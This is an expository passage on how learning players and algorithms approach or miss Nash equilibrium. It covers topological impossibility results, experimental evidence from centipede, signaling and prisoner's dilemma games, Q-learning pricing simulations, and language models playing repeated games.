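### Loops of equilibria

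In some games, no deterministic learning process is guaranteed to reach Nash equilibrium, no matter how slow it is or how well informed the players are. Milionis and colleagues show this with a game that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens published in 1986.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Middle** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

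Six cells of this table are equilibria: (Top, Left), (Top, Right), (Middle, Right), (Middle, Centre), (Bottom, Centre) and (Bottom, Left). Each cell differs from the next in one player's action, as the last does from the first, and any mixture between two neighbours is also an equilibrium. The equilibria therefore form a closed loop.

Milionis and colleagues require a learning process to converge in the sense that its chain recurrent points are exactly the game's Nash equilibria. A point is chain recurrent if play that starts there can return to it with arbitrarily small nudges along the way. Charles Conley proved that every continuous deterministic process ends up in its set of chain recurrent points, so play that meets this requirement cannot settle or cycle outside the set of Nash equilibria.

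No continuous learning process can reach Nash equilibrium from every starting point in this game. Such a process would draw the whole strategy space onto the loop of equilibria. The strategy space has no hole and the loop has one, and a continuous process cannot create a hole. For the same reason, a disc cannot be pushed entirely onto its rim without tearing.

The result extends to ε-Nash equilibria for ε up to about 0.09, with payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, and to all games close enough to this one. But the extension depends on the demanding requirement that every approximate equilibrium be chain recurrent, so a process fails if play merely passes through some approximate equilibria on its way to an exact one.

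The requirement matters because the loop depends on a coincidence in the payoffs. Almost all games are non-degenerate, which for two players means that no mixture of k actions has more than k pure best responses. Biggar and colleagues describe two kinds of process that converge in every non-degenerate game. In the simpler kind, all players move straight toward one chosen equilibrium. The other kind divides the space of strategies into regions, each with its own equilibrium, and blends the directions of movement where regions meet.

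Neither process is a plausible account of learning, because players would have to solve a very hard problem to take a single step. A step of the simpler process reveals a line on which an equilibrium lies, and Biggar and colleagues show that a computer can quickly find an equilibrium on a known line. If these steps were easy to compute, every problem in PPAD would be easy to solve. Steps of the other process would reveal whether a game has one equilibrium or several, so if they were easy to compute, randomised algorithms could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

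Biggar and colleagues conjecture that a learning process with easily computed steps can converge to Nash equilibrium in every game only if every problem in PPAD is easy to solve. They prove a weaker result for processes with an easily computed measure of progress that improves at every step until play reaches an equilibrium. If such a process existed, PPAD would equal CLS, one of its subclasses, which few complexity theorists expect.

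The full conjecture is harder to prove because a process might take exponentially many easy steps. Biggar and colleagues show that the obvious proof strategy, querying the process at a modest number of points and working out an equilibrium from its answers, fails unless PPAD is easy. An adversary can answer each query with a tiny step of a standard adjustment process closely related to Nash's map of 1951, which the questioner could have computed alone. The adversary can then complete these answers into a process that converges from every starting point. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture.

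Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, find loops in games with continuous choices, where computing a Nash equilibrium is often out of reach and learners look for local equilibria instead. In a local equilibrium, no player can gain, to first order, by a small change of strategy. In their main example, player 1 chooses a point x in a cube, player 2 chooses a point y in the same cube, and player 1 receives from player 2

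x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − x₂ + ½|x − y|².

Player 2 does best by copying x, so at a local equilibrium y = x and no small change in x raises the first four terms. This happens at the centre of the cube and on a loop of six of its edges. For example, on the edge from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0), changing x₁ makes no difference, and raising x₂ or x₃ does not help. None of these points is a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 could always gain by jumping to a distant corner.

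Soleymani and colleagues prove that no continuous deterministic process can leave every equilibrium on the loop fixed and also make play converge uniformly to the loop from every starting point. The result still holds after small changes in the payoffs, and for processes with finite memory in the form that standard methods use. It does not apply to processes that randomise, jump, move along the loop or converge to one selected point. The last exception makes the result much less important in practice, because a learner normally needs to find only one equilibrium. The result still limits proofs, because nobody can show that a method converges by finding a quantity that falls steadily to zero on the full set of equilibria.

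### Games in which learning does converge

Learning works much better in games with the right structure, such as potential games. In these games, a single function, called the potential, changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches action. Suppose two friends each get 1 if they meet, the first gets an extra 0.3 for going to the east café, and the second gets an extra 0.4 for going west. The potential is 1 if they meet, plus 0.3 if the first friend is in the east, plus 0.4 if the second is in the west. If they take turns switching to better choices, the potential rises with each switch. Because it has only finitely many values, they must eventually stop, and they can stop only at an equilibrium. If they switch simultaneously, they may keep missing each other, so learning rules for these games often make players somewhat reluctant to change.

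In two-player zero-sum games, a player who knows their own payoffs also knows the opponent's, so uncoupled rules no longer lack any information. Under many rules, the players' average strategies converge to equilibrium, but users often want the current strategies to converge too, which researchers call last-iterate convergence. Ordinary Hedge does not achieve this, for example in matching pennies. Optimistic versions of Hedge, which use recent payoffs as a forecast, do achieve it if players can see what all their actions would have earned.

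This is harder for players who see only their own payoffs, because they must try inferior strategies to gain information while staying close to equilibrium. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for zero-sum games in which each player chooses from a convex set, such as the set of mixed strategies, and payoffs are linear in each player's choice. With high probability, the strategies in round T form an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε of order T^(−1/4), up to logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the game, so halving ε takes about 16 times as many rounds.

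Their rule works in phases. An optimistic algorithm whose average converges runs in the background and takes one step per phase. Throughout each phase, each player uses a strategy very close to the running average of that algorithm's choices, with small deviations to measure what other choices would earn. Phase t needs about t³ rounds for accurate measurements, so t phases take about t⁴ rounds, and the error after t phases is of order 1/t.

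In the more common setting, players draw an action from their mixed strategy and see only the payoff from that action. The best known rate improved from T^(−1/8) in 2023 to T^(−1/5) in 2025, and no learning rule can do better than T^(−1/3). In Maiti and colleagues' setting, players observe the exact expected payoff of their mixed strategies, so the rates for the two settings are not directly comparable.

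### Is Nash equilibrium the right target?

One response is to give up Nash equilibrium as the general prediction of game theory. Biggar and colleagues propose starting instead from a model of behaviour, the replicator dynamic, which is Hedge with a vanishingly small learning rate. They define the "meaning" of a game as the function from players' starting points to the long-run patterns of their play, which may be equilibria, cycles or something more complicated. They conjecture that an efficient algorithm can describe these patterns for every game.

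This predicts what happens both in Shapley's game and in games where play settles. But it replaces a definition that depends only on payoffs with one that depends on a particular learning rule, and players who use another rule may reach a different outcome. The patterns may also be very hard to describe. Soleymani and colleagues cite a proof that regret-minimising players can simulate any computer program, and Milionis and colleagues cite numerical studies in which chaotic play is typical.

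The other response is to keep Nash equilibrium as a prediction only where learning players are likely to reach it. On this view, that means zero-sum and potential games, play near strict equilibria, and small games where players experiment enough to find an equilibrium by search. Elsewhere, correlated equilibrium is the safer prediction, because players can reach it without knowing one another's payoffs. The evidence favours this view, since the positive results cover many games of practical interest and the negative results mostly concern guarantees for all games.

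A proof of Biggar and colleagues' conjecture would confirm that no learning process with manageable steps reaches Nash equilibrium in every game. A counterexample would restore Nash equilibrium as a universal long-run prediction, but reaching it might take more rounds than real players could complete. If PPAD problems are as hard as they seem, fast convergence in every game is impossible either way. How useful Nash equilibrium is as a prediction therefore depends less on the conjecture than on how many of the games people and firms play have a structure that makes learning converge, and how quickly it converges.

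## What people and algorithms do when they play repeatedly

Laboratory markets often settle close to Nash equilibrium, but in many of them the other equilibrium concepts predict nearly the same outcome. In 1991 Alvin Roth and colleagues had nine buyers bid in five-cent steps for an object worth $10 to each of them. The Nash price is $9.95 or $10. *Behavioral Economics Doomed* (Levine 2012) reports that every group had reached this price by the seventh of ten auctions.

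Even regret minimisers would have had to pay almost the full value of the object. Ignoring the five-cent steps, the combined gain of n buyers in a coarse correlated equilibrium is at most n/eⁿ⁻¹ of that value. With nine buyers this is 0.3%, so the average price cannot fall below about $9.97. Two buyers could keep the price down to 26% of the value, so the same auction with two buyers would be a much sharper test.

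Behavior in some markets does rule out a particular learning rule. Angela Sutan and Marc Willinger had groups of five suppliers choose quantities for 40 rounds. If the suppliers had expected each price to repeat the last one, the price would have swung between 0 and 100. Instead, it stayed near the Nash price of 65 after about ten rounds in all three groups. Fudenberg and Levine calculate in *Whither Game Theory?* (2016) that suppliers who averaged the last two prices would also have converged, at about the observed speed.

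### Mistakes that players cannot see

Games in which players move in sequence can have self-confirming equilibria that are not Nash equilibria, because players do not see what their opponents would have done in parts of the game that were not reached. In the best-shot game, for example, the first player chooses a contribution and the second sees it before choosing their own. Both receive a benefit that depends only on the larger contribution. If one player contributes $3.28 and the other nothing, the contributor earns $0.42 and the other earns $3.70. A first player who contributes nothing should therefore expect the second to contribute.

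Vesna Prasnikar and Roth had players keep the same position for ten rounds. When players knew that their opponents had the same payoffs, no first mover contributed in the last eight rounds. When they knew only their own payoffs, most matches still ended with one player contributing $3.28 and the other nothing, but in over half of these the first mover paid. Those first movers gave up $3.28 a round and never saw that the second player would have paid if they had not. A Nash equilibrium with an empty threat could explain all first movers paying, but not some paying while others did not. A self-confirming equilibrium in which first movers hold different beliefs allows this mix. Levine, however, thinks that all existing theories do badly on this game (*Theory and Long Term Play in Experimental Economics*).

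In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take a growing pot of money or pass. Whoever takes gets 80% of the pot, and each pass doubles it. If both players care only about money, the first player takes immediately in every Nash equilibrium. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested a four-move version in 1992. The table shows the choices that Levine reports, along with the calculated value of passing for a player who knows how others actually play and makes the best choices afterwards.

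| Move | Player | Share who took the money | Payoff from taking | Average payoff from passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 8% | $0.40 | $1.02 |
| 2 | Second | 49% | $0.80 | $1.10 |
| 3 | First | 75% | $1.60 | $1.81 |
| 4 | Second | 82% | $3.20 | $1.60 |

Passing at the last move is generous, since it costs the second player $1.60 and gives the first player $5.60 more. Because 18% of second players do this, passing earns more on average at every earlier move, so it is surprising that players take the money as early as they do.

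On these figures, the two players together lose about $0.29 a game compared with the best they could do. About $0.03 of this comes from generosity at the last move, when the opponent has no choices left to predict. The other $0.26 comes from taking too early. A player who takes ends the game and so doesn't see what passing would have earned. Mistaken beliefs about later moves could therefore explain almost 90% of the loss.

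*Measuring Players' Losses in Experimental Games* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1997) estimates players' losses in three experiments, allowing for choices that are wrong against the opponents' actual play but best given what the player has seen. Average losses were between $0.03 and $0.64 per player, with stakes between $2 and $30. By this standard, people come fairly close to equilibrium even when their choices differ greatly from the textbook prediction.

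Players can behave very differently and still lose little, however. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Players who cared only about money would accept any positive offer. In the tenth round of an experiment by Roth and colleagues, 13 of 27 proposers offered $5, and nobody refused. Eleven offered between $4 and $4.75, and 27% of these offers were refused. Levine puts the loss in this game at about $0.99 out of $10, most of it due to proposers who misjudged which offers would be refused. But Levine acknowledges that if equilibrium allows a loss of that size, offering $0.05 is an equilibrium too. Small losses narrowed the range of outcomes substantially in only one of Fudenberg and Levine's three experiments.

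Losses also cannot show whether a player has a wrong belief or cares about something other than money. Healy, in *Epistemic Experiments*, asked players what they expected and how much they valued each outcome. In the centipede game, selfish players passed early because they correctly believed that altruistic opponents would pass back. In the prisoner's dilemma, many players cooperated even though they knew they would get outcomes they liked less, which neither wrong beliefs nor altruism can explain.

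### Changing only what players can learn

*Learning Theory and Heterogeneous Play in a Signaling-Game Experiment* (Fudenberg and Vespa, 2019) reports a cleaner test, which keeps the Nash prediction fixed and changes the feedback. A sender is Red or Blue with equal probability and chooses In or Out. If the sender chooses In, a receiver who cannot see the colour chooses square or triangle. Payoffs are in dollars, with the sender's listed first.

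| Sender's choice | Receiver chooses square | Receiver chooses triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Red sender, In | 20, 20 | 16, 16 |
| Blue sender, In | 18, 16 | 5, 18 |
| Either sender, Out | 15, 15 | 15, 15 |

Red senders always do better by choosing In, so at least half the senders who choose In are Red. This makes square the receiver's best choice, so Blue senders should choose In too. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for all senders to choose In and the receiver to choose square. The same argument rules out any other correlated equilibrium in which a mediator's advice does not depend on the sender's colour.

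Players knew only their own payoffs and met a random partner in each of 120 rounds. In one treatment, senders drew a new colour every round, so they could use what they learned as Red when they were Blue. In the other, each sender kept one colour throughout. A permanently Blue sender who stayed out never saw what receivers did, so staying out could be self-confirming.

In the last 20 rounds, every Red sender chose In and receivers chose square about 95% of the time. Of the 45 senders whose colour changed, 33.3% always chose Out when Blue, compared with 48.9% of the 45 permanently Blue senders, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.023). Almost all the permanently Blue senders who settled on Out had collected very little information. Choosing In would have earned them about $17.40 a round on average instead of $15.

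Self-confirming equilibrium predicts this difference, but Nash equilibrium does not. If players maximise average earnings, neither concept explains why a third of the senders stayed out even when they could learn from Red rounds. Fudenberg and Vespa suggest risk aversion, because receivers still occasionally chose triangle, which cost a Blue sender $10. In a separate treatment where a computer with a fixed strategy replaced the receiver, some participants' choices to stay out were consistent with this explanation.

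### Misreading the feedback

Players can also make mistakes when they see all the information they need. In a 2014 experiment by Fudenberg and Alexander Peysakhovich, a computer seller drew a value v uniformly between 0 and 10 and accepted any bid above v. The object was worth v + k to the buyer, who knew k. A bid of b is accepted with probability b/10, and when it is, v averages b/2. The average profit is therefore (b/10)(k − b/2), which is highest when b = k.

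The two Berk–Nash predictions in the table are for a buyer who thinks the value of the goods does not depend on the bid.

| | k = 3 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Best bid | 3 | 6 |
| Berk–Nash bid, if the buyer sees the value of all goods | 4 | 5.5 |
| Berk–Nash bid, if the buyer sees the value only of goods it buys | 2 | 4 |
| Average bid that players settled on | 5.18 | A little under 6 |

Neither kind of misspecified buyer bids as much as 5.18. That bid earns 0.21 a round on average, less than half of the 0.45 that a bid of 3 earns. According to Fudenberg and Levine's 2016 review, simulated buyers who rely heavily on recent results reproduce both averages, and even after 20 rounds the players gave most weight to their last two observations. When players saw the average of ten results rather than each one, they moved to the best bid. Their bids would not have improved so easily if they had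 held a fixed wrong model, which suggests that the problem was how they used the data.

A misspecified model explains other experiments better. In 2011, Steffen Huck, Philippe Jehiel and Tom Rutter had people play more than one game and sometimes told them only their opponents' average behavior across all the games. With this pooled feedback, play settled far from Nash equilibrium and close to what players would do if they thought opponents behaved the same way in every game. Esponda and Pouzo's concept covers this case because the average is the best-fitting belief for someone who does not distinguish between the games.

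People can keep using a wrong model despite a great deal of evidence. In an experiment that Ignacio Esponda, Emanuel Vespa and Sevgi Yuksel published in 2024, participants estimated the chance that a project would succeed after a positive test result. Only 15% of projects succeeded and the test was right 80% of the time, so the correct answer was 0.12/(0.12 + 0.17), or 41%. Many participants ignored the 15% and answered 80%, and many kept making mistakes of this kind over 200 rounds of feedback. Those who were not told the two percentages and had to rely on the feedback learned better. This fits the Berk–Nash assumption that players do not question their model. But the experiment had no opponents, and in a game an opponent might exploit the error and make it easier to notice.

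### Convergence, cycles and cooperation

Direct tests of Bayesian learning give mixed results. Cox, Shachat and Walker (2001), in *An Experiment to Evaluate Bayesian Learning of Nash Equilibrium Play*, tested Jordan's model, in which players know only their own payoffs and learn about their opponents' by playing. They designed an example in which the model makes a unique prediction in nearly every round. When the real game had one pure equilibrium, play converged to it, even though the players had not learned everything about each other's payoffs. When it had two, the players did not follow the model. The games with two equilibria are the harder test, because simpler rules such as fictitious play also often predict convergence to a unique equilibrium.

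*A Simple Test of Learning Theory* describes an experiment with fixed pairs of players and two three-action games, each with a single, mixed equilibrium. Learning theory predicted that players would approach the equilibrium in one game and, if payoffs were high enough, keep cycling around it in the other. Play cycled strongly in both games, but average play was close to equilibrium.

Such averages cannot distinguish Nash equilibrium from other correlated equilibria. For example, players who cycled evenly through the six winning combinations of Shapley's game would use each number a third of the time, as in the Nash equilibrium, but their play would be a different correlated equilibrium. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to compare how often each combination occurs and check each player's swap regret.

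Repeated prisoner's dilemmas show more clearly that people do not simply minimise regret. Pedro Dal Bó had people play up to ten matches, each against a new partner. Some matches had exactly four rounds. Others continued after each round with probability 3/4, based on a die roll, so they lasted four rounds on average. In their first match, players cooperated 40% of the time when the length was random and 32% when it was fixed. After six matches, they cooperated 46% and 18% of the time, respectively. So players learned to cooperate less when they knew which round would be the last, as Nash equilibrium predicts, but not when they didn't know. Regret minimisers would eventually stop cooperating in both cases, although ten matches may be too few for them to do so.

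Initial beliefs also seem to matter, as Kalai and Lehrer's theory implies. With payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when only one player defects, patient players can cooperate in equilibrium if the discount factor is at least 1/2. In practice, the threshold is closer to 2/3. Above 2/3, tit for tat is better than always defecting for a player who thinks the opponent is equally likely to use either. Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette compared 28 experimental conditions from 11 studies and found that this second threshold predicts cooperation fairly well. Even in conditions that favour cooperation, they estimate that 10 to 20% of players always defect. In a related experiment, such players earned substantially less than those who used tit for tat. Always defecting could be self-confirming, since someone who does it never sees how a partner would reward cooperation.

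### Pricing algorithms

Researchers can run algorithms for millions of rounds and inspect the strategies they learn. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated two firms that set prices with Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much each action earns in each situation. Each firm chose among 15 prices based on the previous round's prices and used a discount factor of 0.95. The algorithms tried random prices less and less often, and a run ended when neither firm's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

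In the main example this took about 850,000 rounds on average, and the firms' final profits were 85% of the way from the one-round Nash level to the monopoly level. Across many settings of the learning parameters, the figure was between 70% and 90%. It was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. When the researchers forced one firm to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

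In standard pricing games of this kind, the one-round Nash equilibrium is also the only correlated equilibrium, so firms with vanishing swap regret would have charged competitive prices. The high prices are compatible with a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, where the threat of a price war sustains them. In many runs, but not all, the two firms' strategies were exact best responses to each other.

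Later simulations suggest that high prices do not always depend on such threats. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices stay high when an algorithm updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged. When it also works out what other prices would have earned and updates its estimates for them, prices fall to or near competitive levels. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin also attribute some apparently collusive prices to insufficient exploration. On this account, the algorithms resemble players in a self-confirming equilibrium, because they would find a better price if they tested it.

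The high price alone does not show which of these explanations is right. Forcing one firm to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did, shows whether its rival retaliates. Retraining one firm while holding the other's strategy fixed would show whether the first had missed a more profitable strategy. If it had, the pair was not in Nash equilibrium.

### Language models

Language models can adopt a strategy without thousands of rounds of play because they start with a great deal of knowledge. In a study published in 2025, Elif Akata and colleagues had several models play two-player, two-action games for ten rounds. GPT-4, a 2023 model, did well in games that reward self-interest. In the prisoner's dilemma, it never cooperated again after its opponent defected once, even if the opponent cooperated in every later round.

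In another game, the two players wanted to choose the same option but preferred different ones, like the friends who choose between two cafés. GPT-4 coordinated badly with a partner that simply alternated between the options. It recognised the pattern when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's moves, and it coordinated better when it had to state a prediction before choosing. So its beliefs were good enough, but it did not best respond to them. Nash, self-confirming and Berk–Nash equilibrium all assume that players best respond, so none of them describes this behaviour. Newer models may well connect prediction and choice better.

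The prisoner's dilemma result is harder to interpret. Permanent defection looks like a grudge, but it is also the most profitable response to an opponent that cooperates whatever the model does. A better test would use an opponent that defects once and then cooperates only as long as the model does. A model that responds to its opponent would return to cooperating, at least until the last rounds, while a model that always punishes a defection permanently would keep defecting and earn less.
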